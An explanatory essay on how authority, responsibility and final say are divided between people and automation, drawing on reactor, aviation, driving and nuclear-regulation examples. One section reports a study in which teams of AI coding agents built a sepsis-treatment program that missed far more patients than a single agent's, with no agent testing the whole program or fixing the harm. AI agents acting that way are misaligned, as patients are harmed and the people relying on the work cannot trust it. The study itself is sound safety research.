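*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) lists "responsibility–authority double binds", along with conflicts between goals, among the things that shape how people behave in hazardous jobs. A person in a double bind is responsible for an outcome but lacks the authority to bring it about. If the reactor operator cuts the water, she breaks the site rule, even if she turns out to be right. If she waits for the supervisor and the vessel bursts, she has failed to run the reactor safely. The fault lies in the two documents, so better training would not fix it.

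Researchers working on highly automated cars later added ability to the pair, which gives the test of a sound arrangement from the first section. In symbols, for any one person, let *B* be the set of functions they are able to carry out, *A* the set they have authority over, and *R* the set they are responsible for. The arrangement is consistent if

*R* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *B*

Ability here also includes having the necessary tools and staff. The condition applies to machines too, so an automated controller should not have authority over a situation it can't handle.

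These researchers distinguish all three from *control*, which means influencing what happens. Control requires ability and authority, but a person can have both and still do nothing. Assigning responsibility beforehand is partly meant to give them a reason to act. The authority to change who is in control is separate again. A car's software might be allowed to propose that the driver take over but not to force the change. Designers often leave this authority out of the table, and it matters most when the person and the machine disagree and the question is which of them has final authority.

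### Counting the mismatches

*Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) credits David Woods with first identifying authority–responsibility mismatches, in 1985. These mismatches create extra work that seldom appears in a job description, because whoever is responsible for a function that someone else performs has to find out how it is going, keep watching and perhaps step in.

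Pritchett, Kim and Feigh turned the idea into a measurement, one of eight that they describe in *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014). For each function *f*, let *a*(*f*) be the party that performs it and *r*(*f*) the party that answers for it. The mismatch count is

*M* = the number of functions for which *a*(*f*) ≠ *r*(*f*)

A second figure, the monitoring load, is the sum of *n* × *t* over all mismatched functions, where *n* is the number of checks a function needs during a flight or shift and *t* is the number of minutes each check takes.

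A mismatch is milder than a double bind. A pilot who answers for what the autopilot does can usually switch it off, so the burden is the effort of watching it. In a double bind, watching doesn't help, because the person who sees the trouble isn't allowed to act on it. The count doesn't distinguish between the two, so a designer should mark the double binds separately.

Johnson's NASA report applies the same eight measures to four ways of dividing the work between the pilot and the flight computer in a simulated airliner descending into Los Angeles. In the most automated version, the computer receives air traffic instructions directly and follows them. In the next, the pilot receives the instructions and enters them into the computer. In the mixed version, the pilot sets the targets for the descent while the computer follows the route, and in the mostly manual version, the pilot sets all the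 targets. A simulated pilot flew each version 90 times, with varying habits, limits on how many tasks it could handle at once, and disturbances such as a late clearance to descend.

| Division of work | Mismatches | Pilot actions per flight, with no limit on tasks | Interruptions of pilot procedures per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 3 | 543 | 0.18 |
| Mostly automated | 2 | 544 | 0.22 |
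| Mixed | 1 | 902 | 0.99 |
| Mostly manual | 0 | 773 | 1.03 |

The three mismatches in the most automated version are in managing the vertical profile, managing the waypoints along the route, and communicating with air traffic control. For the waypoints alone, the pilot must monitor progress, watch the distance to the next waypoint, and confirm that the computer has selected the right one.

The most automated version required significantly fewer actions from the simulated pilot than the mixed one, but its difference from the mostly manual version was not statistically significant. Monitoring made up most of the work in the two automated versions, and it was generally the first task the pilot dropped on reaching the limit on simultaneous tasks. Johnson built that priority into the model, so the result is not evidence of how real pilots behave. But a busy person will probably drop monitoring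 first too, which is a risk in a design with many mismatches because it depends on monitoring to stay safe.

The mismatch count is also a poor guide on its own. The mostly manual version had no mismatches but about five times as many interruptions as the automated ones. Which versions did better also depended on the disturbance. After a late clearance to descend, the automated versions spent over 40 percent longer away from the planned descent path than the other two. With an unexpected tailwind, the more manual versions did worse. A designer who chose a version based on one disturbance would have been wrong about the other, which is the reason for assigning functions separately for each abnormal condition.

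The mismatch counts depend on who is held responsible for the functions the autopilot performs. Johnson assumed that an autopilot certified to control heading, airspeed and vertical speed is also responsible for those three functions. If the pilot is responsible for them instead, as many airlines would probably insist, the counts become 6, 5, 4 and 3. The order stays the same, but the mostly manual version is no longer free of mismatches.

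Ijtsma and colleagues applied the method to three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport under one air traffic controller. They divided the work into eight blocks, such as speed control and the handling of abnormal situations, and combined five ways of dividing authority between air and ground with five ways of dividing responsibility. Five of the 25 combinations have no mismatches between authority and responsibility. Mismatches reach their maximum of eight when the crews do everything and the controller is responsible for all of it. They found that the total demand on each party depended more on its responsibilities than on its authority. An even split of authority also required a lot of communication, because each side repeatedly needed information that the other had set.

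The simulated crews and controller never made mistakes or acted late, and the program added a monitoring action every time someone performed a mismatched task. The finding about responsibility therefore follows partly from the model's design. Real controllers would skip some of those checks. The simulation can still show, before anyone builds the equipment, how much checking a proposed arrangement relies on.

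### A worked example

The table below divides six functions of the invented reactor. The last column is the same in normal operation and during a leak, because the job descriptions don't distinguish between the two.

| Function | Acts in normal running | Acts when the coil leaks into a hot vessel | Answers for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ingredients | Operator | Operator | Operator |
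| Hold the temperature | Controller | Controller | Operator |
| Stir the contents | Controller | Controller | Operator |
| Notice a leaking coil | Nobody | Nobody | Operator |
| Cut the cooling water | Operator | Shift supervisor | Operator |
| Inject a chemical that stops the reaction | Shift supervisor | Shift supervisor | Shift supervisor |

In normal running there are two mismatches, the temperature and the stirring. If the operator spends half a minute checking the temperature and the valve every five minutes, and a quarter of a minute checking the stirrer every ten minutes, monitoring takes 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 minutes an hour, which is manageable. During a leak, the cooling water becomes a third mismatch, and it is also a double bind.

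Two more faults don't show up in the count. The first is a gap, since nobody has the means to notice a leaking coil, although the operator is responsible for it. The second breaks the condition that authority should not exceed ability. The supervisor has both authority and responsibility for injecting the chemical, so the row looks sound, but the supervisor can't inject it from the far end of the site.

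The valve-position alarm from the previous section would fill the gap and leave fifteen minutes to act. The company could then resolve the double bind by either giving the operator authority to cut the water to a hot vessel or making the supervisor answer for that decision. Either change would reduce the count during a leak from three to two.

Giving the operator authority to act is better than moving the responsibility to the supervisor. If it takes six minutes to work out that the coil is leaking and one to close the valve, the operator would finish with eight minutes to spare. If the supervisor needs fifteen minutes to reach the control room, the valve will already be at its limit. The supervisor could authorise the cut by radio, but the decision would then depend on the operator's report and on the supervisor answering. Moving the responsibility is fairer to the operator and costs almost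 nothing, but it leaves the vessel in as much danger as before.

Moving the authority to the operator also creates a risk, because she could mistake ordinary warming for a leak and cut the cooling to a reaction that needs it. For her to use the authority well, the company would have to train her to tell the two apart and give her a second sign to check, such as a rising level in the vessel.

### What the US nuclear rule requires in writing

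American nuclear companies that use a new licensing route for advanced reactors, Part 53 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, must put much of this in writing. Part 53 has been in force since 29 April 2026. Its section *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires each applicant to submit a *concept of operations*. This document covers the plant's goals, the roles and responsibilities of staff and automation, staffing, training, and how the company will manage normal running, emergencies, maintenance and tests.

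The applicant must also analyse how the plant will fulfil its safety functions and describe who or what will perform each. Under the rule, this can be human action, automation, active safety features, passive safety features or inherent safety characteristics. A pump is an active feature, cooling by natural circulation is passive, and a fuel whose reaction slows as it heats has an inherent safety characteristic. These options are wider than those Fitts offered, since the best choice for a function may be neither a person nor a computer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Design requirements* add that the company must evaluate the design and the human actions together and use the result to shape both the plant and the concept of operations.

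The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) previously left function allocation to guidance, and it explained the change in its response to comments on the draft rule (NRC, 2026). The older rules set how many licensed operators a plant needs on each shift, on the assumption that all plants run in much the same way. Part 53 lets applicants propose their own staffing, and the NRC can't judge a proposal without knowing what the staff will do. In some designs, for example, the operator also has other jobs around the site. Reviewing the control room's alarm display would not be enough for such a design, because the operator may be out in the plant and unable to hear the alarm.

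Three of the requirements directly concern anomalies. The displays must show when the process is approaching a limit and when it has passed one, which addresses the problem of automation compensating silently. Licensed operators must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they work. The staffing plan must specify how an engineer will be available to help the shift in a situation "not covered by procedures or training". The engineer needs a relevant degree or a professional licence, and must know the plant.

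A written allocation can easily leave a gap, as the draft of the shutdown requirement did. The draft gave operators the ability to shut down the reactor at plants that need no human action in an accident, but omitted it for plants that do. A commenter pointed out that the draft didn't say where operators at the second group of plants had to be, so they might work off site with no means of shutting the reactor down. The NRC agreed and extended the requirement to both groups.

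Industry commenters objected to requiring the engineer. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, argued that better designs and training had made an engineer on every shift unnecessary, and that a four-year degree was the wrong qualification to require. The regulator replied that the engineer could be off site, as long as someone answers requests for help in good time. It kept the degree requirement, reasoning that a novel incident requires an understanding of basic science and engineering that operators may not get from training on known events. In Rasmussen's terms, the rule provides someone for knowledge-based work, but that person may be helping by telephone, knowing the state of the plant only from what the shift can tell them.

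The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* set out who may act during operation. The company must keep to its approved staffing. Only licensed operators may handle the controls, and a licensed operator must be monitoring the plant while anyone works other equipment that could affect the reactor's power. Changes to the core, such as loading fuel, must be directly supervised by a licensed person who has no other duties meanwhile, with an exception for plants that refuel while running. When a reactor follows the demand for electricity automatically, an operator, a control system or an automatic protection system must be able to refuse a dangerous demand at once, so the rule allows a machine to hold this authority. A separate paragraph covers departures from the licence in an emergency.

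### Plants that need nobody to act

Part 53 sorts plants into two classes. At an *interaction-dependent* plant, people have a role in limiting an accident. A *self-reliant* plant has to reach a safe end state without relying on human action. The NRC classifies a plant by whether its safety relies on the operator, not by how automated it is. An applicant may meet the criteria through automation, natural physical behaviour or some other means. But when a commenter asked the NRC to add digital software to the features that count as protection against human failures, it refused because it wanted very robust mechanisms for that purpose.

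At a self-reliant plant, no safety function has a person in the "acts" column of the table above. The plant still needs licensed operators, partly because the Atomic Energy Act makes the regulator license anyone who handles a reactor's controls. The operators must also monitor every fuelled reactor continually, provide "continuity of responsibility" for the plant, send out maintenance staff and put the emergency plan into effect. They can shut the reactor down as well. The regulator said it did not want to discourage companies from letting operators add a further layer of protection.

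Their licensing requirements are lighter because they qualify under a general licence written into the rule, without an individual application or a medical examination. The company reports their names once a year. In its analysis of the draft, the regulator estimated that this would save about two million dollars per plant.

Commenters criticized this arrangement as both too strict and too lax. One thought it excessive to require training simulators for people to whom the design assigns no safety function. Another wanted these operators to meet much the same licensing and medical standards as other operators. The regulator kept the simulator requirement and left out the medical examination. A third commenter noticed that the draft seemed to require every layer of protection to be independent of people, so the regulator changed the wording to require only that the plant's protection involve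 no *important* human actions.

The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted a plant to qualify if it could go 72 hours without human help. The regulator answered that a fixed period is meaningless unless the plant has reached a safe end state by then. This seems right, because a plant that stays safe for 72 hours and then needs an operator still depends on human action, only later. That operator will have had no more practice than the operators Bainbridge described.

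Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies asked for a simpler rule that would give a single manager on each shift both authority and responsibility for everything that happens. The regulator called this overly restrictive and said it would review roles as part of each design. A remote plant with one operator may not need a shift manager. But Keller's rule would have legally prohibited the double bind in the reactor example, while Part 53 relies on someone noticing it in the paperwork.

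### AI agents with granted authority

Companies that run online services are starting to face the same design decision. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI systems that help find and repair faults in such services. It treats autonomy as a matter of authority rather than capability, and grades each system by the most that system does without a new human decision. A system that diagnoses faults very well but can only read data therefore ranks below a simpler one that may restart a server on its own.

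Zhao and colleagues' scale has five levels, each with a human responsibility. At the lowest level, the system analyses data it has been given and a person interprets the result. A *copilot* recommends an action, and a person carries it out. A *read-only investigator* chooses its own queries, and a person approves its conclusions. A *supervised operator* carries out an action after a person has approved it. At the highest level, the system carries out reversible actions of kinds that people approved in advance, while people set the policy and review exceptions. Each step up the scale requires more safeguards, including a kill switch at the highest level.

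This is another scale of levels, but it avoids one of the old objections by listing the person's responsibility beside the system's authority. It also makes it easy to see the mismatch at the top level, where the system acts but a person is responsible. The supervised level is better in principle because a person authorises every action, but Mitchell and colleagues' account of users who stop reading what they approve suggests that this authority can become nominal.

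Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems, of which 14 were copilots, six were read-only investigators and only two could make changes. Those two worked within tight limits, and neither had been through a controlled trial in live service. The count covers only systems that researchers had evaluated, so companies may well be granting more authority in private.

People seem to connect authority with responsibility intuitively. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who said they would accept less autonomy from AI on tasks where they were responsible for the outcome. What they actually allow when they are busy may differ.

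### Responsibility inside a team of agents

When several agents share a job, part of it can end up being no one's responsibility, as happens with people. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine built on the same model. In each team, a manager agent split a programming task into eight parts, one for each coder agent.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient. They could not do both. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one discharged, the lowest possible average is

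(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between money and missed cases, and Srinivasan and colleagues took the single agent's choice as the standard.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and five points or less with the two weakest. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. So a company can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

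Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. Another model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, found that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to about 4 points. This is a statistical association, and it was much weaker on the news task, but it fits the way the agents worked. A coder that kept to its own module was following instructions, and no agent was assigned the safety of the whole program.

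The remedies they tried were in effect different ways of assigning responsibility. Making agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system didn't close the gap, and neither did telling the coders to report concerns to the manager. One possible reason is that the manager could read the files but had no tools to edit them, so it was responsible for the work but couldn't fix it directly.

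Naming one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any coder's files. This raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average, although the effect was uneven on two of the five models. Adding a safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, raised the gain to 32 points and was the most reliable remedy on both programming tasks. The specification alone raised the score by 15 points. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found harm, so it probably worked by making each agent more cautious.

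All the models came from Anthropic, and a higher safety score always meant higher costs or fewer views, so a company with different priorities might not want the full gain in safety. The experiment also covered only the team. A safety lead can check and repair the program, but the hospital that uses it still has to name someone responsible for the patients sent home.

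## Deciding whether the person or the machine has the last word

Suppose the company changes the site rule to let the reactor operator cut the cooling water. She works out that the coil is leaking and sets the valve to closed. Seconds later the controller, still reading a warm vessel, opens it again. She now has the right to stop the water but can't do so in practice, so she still lacks authority. *Final authority* is the power to prevail when person and machine disagree. Designers have to assign it in advance, without knowing which will be right.

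### Three answers

Most design guidance gives final authority to the human. The aviation researcher Charles Billings made this a principle of "human-centered automation" in a 1997 book, reasoning that pilots must be in command of the flight because they are responsible for it. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) applies the principle to machines in general. It presents fourteen design heuristics, drawn from 120 articles and revised after 21 practitioners tried them. One of these, "Defer to People", says that users must be able to take full control because they answer for whatever the system does. This is the condition *R* ⊆ *A* from the previous section, applied to disagreements.

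Besides an off switch, Jalaeian and colleagues want people to have enough spare time to monitor the machine and step in, and they don't want its suggestions to sway people's judgement unduly. They also rank machine interventions by how forceful they are, from displaying data through recommending and interrupting to taking over completely, and advise designers to use the more forceful ones sparingly. They acknowledge that their heuristics still need testing in practice.

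Thomas Sheridan, co-author of the ten-step scale of automation, and Toshiyuki Inagaki start from the same link between responsibility and authority but reach a different conclusion. People are sometimes distracted, mistaken or too slow. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) argues that if a driver had almost no time to respond before an accident, it may be unwise to blame the driver just because the designers had given the driver all the authority. Inagaki and Sheridan would let the machine take over temporarily, without asking, when a person is late in doing something necessary or is about to do something dangerous. Their proposal relies on the other half of the condition, *A* ⊆ *B*, because someone who can't act in time lacks the ability. It conflicts with a literal reading of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have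 their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

Authority could also move during operation to whichever party has better information about the situation. *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes such a scheme for sites where a central computer directs driverless vehicles. Authority can pass from the central computer to a vehicle when the vehicle nears its target, when its sensors contradict the computer's records, or when those records are too old. If neither has reliable information, the vehicle halts and waits for clearance.

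In one simulation, the centre sent two vehicles to a transfer point that its outdated records showed as ready. Both went ahead and were deadlocked after 12 seconds. With the scheme for shifting authority running, the first vehicle received authority at seven seconds, its sensor reading corrected the record, and the centre held the second vehicle back until the point was free. The simulation covers a single scenario with thresholds set by hand, and both parties are software. A time stamp shows how old a computer record is, but a machine that shifted authority based on how well a pilot understands the situation would have to infer that understanding from indirect signs.

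### Warning the driver or braking for them

Inagaki and Sheridan compare a car that warns its driver to brake with one that brakes by itself. In both, the computer first judges whether the traffic is unsafe, for example because the car ahead is slowing sharply. If so, it checks whether the driver is braking, and intervenes only if the driver seems not to be. Either judgement can be wrong. Let

- *d* be the probability that the computer detects a real danger
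- *n* be the probability that it recognises an inactive driver as inactive
- *h* be the probability that the driver heeds a warning in time
- *f* be the probability that it reports a danger when there is none

Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the two judgements fail independently, so the probabilities multiply. When there is a danger and the driver is doing nothing,

P(a warning prevents the accident) = *d* × *n* × *h*

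P(automatic braking prevents the accident) = *d* × *n*

Automatic braking does better whenever some drivers ignore warnings or respond too late. When the road is safe and the driver is not braking, both systems intervene by mistake with probability *f* × *n*.

Inagaki and Sheridan give no numbers, but with invented values of 0.95 for *d*, 0.98 for *n*, 0.8 for *h* and 0.01 for *f*, a warning prevents 74.5% of the accidents and automatic braking prevents 93.1%. The probability of braking by mistake at any safe moment is only 0.0098, but safe moments are far more common than dangerous ones. If one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, the car brakes by mistake about 98 times for every real danger, so roughly 99% of its interventions are errors.

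A false warning is annoying, while false braking may cause a car behind to run into this one. Let *C* be the cost of an accident, *c* the extra cost of a false braking compared with a false warning, and *p* the share of moments that are dangerous. Automatic braking pays if the accidents it prevents beyond those a warning would prevent are worth more than the false brakings cost:

*p* × *d* × *n* × (1 − *h*) × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *n* × *c*

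The *n* cancels, which leaves

*C* / *c* > (1 − *p*) × *f* / [*p* × *d* × (1 − *h*)]

With the values above, an accident has to cost more than about 526 times the extra cost of a false braking. The table shows how this threshold changes, with *d* kept at 0.95.

| Conditions | Dangerous moments | False-alarm rate *f* | Warnings heeded *h* | Threshold for *C* / *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 526 |
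| Drivers have stopped trusting warnings | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 211 |
| An anomaly raises false alarms | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10,525 |
| The anomaly also makes danger more common | 1 in 100 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 104 |

A designer who knows only that the computer will be less reliable in an anomaly can't tell whether it should act, because anomalies can also be more dangerous than ordinary driving. An anomaly may well make the computer's judgement of the traffic worse, and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 raises the threshold above 10,000. That alone would seem to favour leaving the decision to the driver in unfamiliar situations. If one moment in a hundred is dangerous, however, the threshold drops to 104 even with the same false-alarm rate.

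Waiting longer before intervening gives the computer more information and so lowers *f*. But as Inagaki and Sheridan point out, it also leaves a warned driver less time to respond. Waiting is less of a drawback for automatic braking because the driver doesn't have to react.

### Blocking an action or resisting it

Inagaki and Sheridan discuss how a computer could try to stop a driver from doing something dangerous, such as changing lanes in front of a faster car. The computer first has to infer the driver's intention, perhaps from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then check the traffic. Apart from giving a warning, it can respond in two ways. A *soft protection* makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can still turn it by pushing harder. With a *hard protection*, the driver's steering has no effect for a while.

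Let *a* be the probability that the computer recognises an intended lane change, and *b* the probability that the driver gives up on feeling the stiff wheel. For a dangerous lane change,

P(hard protection prevents the accident) = *a* × *d*

P(soft protection prevents the accident) = *a* × *d* × *b*

Soft and hard protection also have the same probability, *a* × *f*, of intervening wrongly in a safe lane change. Under soft protection the driver overrides the intervention and changes lanes, while hard protection prevents the lane change.

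With invented values of 0.9 for both *a* and *b*, and 0.95 for *d* as before, hard protection prevents 85.5% of the accidents and soft protection 77.0%. If one intended lane change in a hundred is dangerous and *f* is 0.01, then by the same reasoning as for braking, hard protection is worthwhile when an accident is more than about ten times as harmful as a wrongly blocked lane change. It is normally far more harmful than that, since the blocked driver may only miss an exit. But drivers sometimes change lanes to avoid a crash. If just one in nine of the wrongly blocked changes were made for this reason, soft protection would be the better choice. Such changes are probably more common in anomalous situations.

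In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki ran with two other colleagues, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it prevented accidents better than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may object to one that forbids what they want to do. They suggest soft protection as a compromise. The computer never made a mistake in these experiments, so they don't show how drivers would feel about automatic braking after dozens of false alarms.

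Airbus and Boeing have made different choices about whether pilots can exceed limits set by the aircraft's computers. Since the A320 entered service in 1988, the computers on Airbus's electronically controlled airliners have normally prevented pilots from banking beyond 67 degrees, stalling, or pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, however far they move the stick. On the Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back when the pilot banks beyond 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes harder can go further. Airbus's approach lets a pilot pull back as hard as possible to avoid a mountain without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall. Boeing's approach lets a pilot exceed a limit in an emergency when staying within it would be more dangerous.

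Both sides of the debate over hard limits can cite China Airlines Flight 006, the 747 that rolled and dived in 1985. Its crew pulled about five times the force of gravity while recovering, twice the Airbus limit, and a hard limit might have made them lose height they needed. But an aircraft with hard protection would probably not have rolled so far.

A hard protection can also act on false readings. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the angle of the airflow froze on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 climbing out of Bilbao. Their readings matched, so the computers rejected the correct reading from the third. The computers then calculated that the plane was close to a stall and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew levelled off. The crew later switched off part of the air-data system, which put the computers into a mode without that protection,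 but few pilots would think of this in the first seconds of a dive.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX nominally had final authority. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the airflow. To counter this, Boeing added a program, MCAS, that pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single angle sensor. Pilots could reverse the stabiliser's movement with a switch on the control wheel, or disconnect its motor with two cutout switches.

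*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) describes the crash of Lion Air Flight 610 on 29 October 2018. The plane's left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down and the crew brought it back up, but MCAS pushed it down again about five seconds after they released their switch. MCAS paused while the flaps were out, then issued more than 20 further nose-down commands in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few, and all 189 people aboard died.

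The pilots' correction also allowed MCAS to act again. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explained in its review of the redesign that releasing the switch reset MCAS. While the sensor still read high, each correction led to a new command.

On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault. They noticed the pattern and used the cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser motor. When they reconnected it, the problem returned, so they disconnected it again and finished the flight adjusting the stabiliser by hand. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also seem to have used the switches, but the stabiliser was already holding the nose down and they had to keep pulling back to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the motor was apparently connected again. The crew made two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose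 down. All 157 people aboard died.

Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and immediately counteract it. It tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that a faulty sensor set off on the real flights. The NTSB said it was examining the assumptions, not the pilots' actions.

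The 737 MAX accidents expose a weakness in Inagaki and Sheridan's model, which treats the computer's errors as separate from the person's response. One faulty sensor caused both the wrong command and a burst of alarms that made the problem harder for the crew to diagnose. Once the sensor had failed, false alarms could also recur for the rest of the flight, rather than being scattered at random among correct readings.

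Jalaeian and colleagues cite the 737 MAX as an example of automation that failed to defer to people. This fairly describes what the crews experienced, but the aircraft did have an override, which one crew used successfully. The override was inadequate because a crew first had to recognise the fault among several alarms, and the most natural correction worked for only five seconds.

Boeing's redesign compares readings from both sensors and allows MCAS to act only once each time the aircraft reaches a steep angle. It also limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can always control the aircraft with the column. A separate monitor stops erroneous stabiliser commands. The FAA required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system. The redesign therefore gives pilots more authority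 over MCAS while relying less on them to intervene in time.

### When there are only seconds

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance computers, which coordinate with each other, advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their computer, and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who did not know what the computers had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

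The rules at the time were not clear enough about which instruction the Tupolev's crew should follow. The International Civil Aviation Organization has since clarified that pilots must follow the computer's advice even if it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The computer's advice therefore overrides the controller's instruction, but the pilot still flies the manoeuvre. The rule also avoids an authority–responsibility mismatch, because the controller is not responsible for separating aircraft while their crews are following the computers' advice.

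The main reason for a fixed rule is that the two manoeuvres only work as a pair. If both crews had followed their computers, the aircraft would probably have missed each other. Letting each crew decide whether the computer or the controller had better information would allow the same contradictory choices. A secondary argument for this rule is that the computers have better information, since they exchange it more often than a controller's radar updates. Markaj and colleagues' scheme avoids contradictory choices only if its thresholds produce one clear answer that every party receives in time.

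Automatic ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft goes further by flying the manoeuvre itself. The US Air Force introduced it on the F-16 in 2014. The computer compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and, just before a crash becomes unavoidable, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in tight turns, and a warning can't help an unconscious pilot, for whom *h* is zero.

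The designers' first aim was to do no harm, their second was to stay out of the pilot's way, and their third was to avoid collisions. They therefore made the system wait until a pilot flying low on purpose would normally have pulled up already. This keeps false alarms rare, as one would expect from Inagaki and Sheridan's reasoning about delay. The system can take over without permission, but a conscious pilot can override the manoeuvre and so still has the last word. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

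### An emergency landing in Colorado

Garmin's Emergency Autoland can fly a small aircraft to a suitable airport and land it without a pilot's help. A passenger can start it with a button, and it also starts by itself if the pilot does nothing for some time or the cabin loses pressure. In effect, these triggers serve as signs that no one aboard is fit to fly.

On 20 December 2025, a King Air carrying two pilots lost pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), the pilots put on oxygen masks and the emergency systems engaged automatically. Autoland flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver and landed it while announcing over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated, although neither pilot was. Their company said they had left the system engaged because of the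 cloud, ice and mountains, the unexplained loss of pressure, and the "binary (all-or-nothing)" way the system worked. It added that they were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

The pilots had final authority and used it to let the machine continue. Whether this was wise depends partly on how reliable Autoland is compared with a conscious crew. The Air Current reports that Garmin could certify the system to a lower reliability standard than airliner equipment because its safety case assumed an incapacitated crew. Garmin declined to specify which requirements regulators had relaxed. Suppose, using invented figures, that Autoland lands safely 99 times in 100. This is an enormous improvement for an unconscious crew, but if a fit crew would land safely 999 times in 1,000, leaving Autoland engaged makes a crash ten times as likely. Ice and mountains may also have made the crew's chances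 considerably worse, so it would be unfair to conclude that they chose badly.

The written limits on Autoland are not easy to interpret either. The flight manual for this aircraft, as quoted by The Air Current, limits Autoland to emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation, but King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes it as a tool for other emergencies too. According to both, a pilot can switch it off.

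The crew also had less information and control than a supervisor needs. The manual does not mention that Autoland can't abandon a landing and try again. The pilots could talk on the emergency frequency, but to change frequency and speak to the tower normally, they would have had to cancel Autoland and take back the whole flight. The tower treated the aircraft as having no working radio. Garmin had concentrated on keeping frightened passengers away from the controls and had thought less about what a conscious pilot would want. The Air Current judges that if the landing had failed, the pilots would almost certainly have been blamed, whether or not they had the information to supervise it properly.

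Garmin says it is learning from the event, but it will have little other service experience to learn from. Ten months later, Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, still counted only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

### A crash in Katy, Texas

A driver using Tesla's driving software can override it by pressing the accelerator. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. A Model 3 with the software engaged was travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph speed limit when the driver overrode the software by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car went straight on at a junction where it had to turn right, then hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a person inside.

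The driver had told police that the software was on, according to Fortune (2026). The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and legal liability is a separate question. Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that NHTSA is also investigating.

A driver might press the accelerator by mistake or while unconscious, in which case the override is not a decision. Pedals, switches and steering wheels respond to unintended inputs as well as deliberate ones, so a rule that the human always prevails would give effect to both. Yet a car that did not respond to its accelerator could trap a driver on a railway crossing. Soft protection could partly distinguish deliberate from unintended presses, for example by making the driver release the pedal and press it again before the car goes far above the speed limit. Some cars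 already restrict power when a driver floors the accelerator close to an obstacle, but usually only at low speeds. Nobody can say whether such a measure would have prevented this crash until investigators establish why the driver pressed the pedal.

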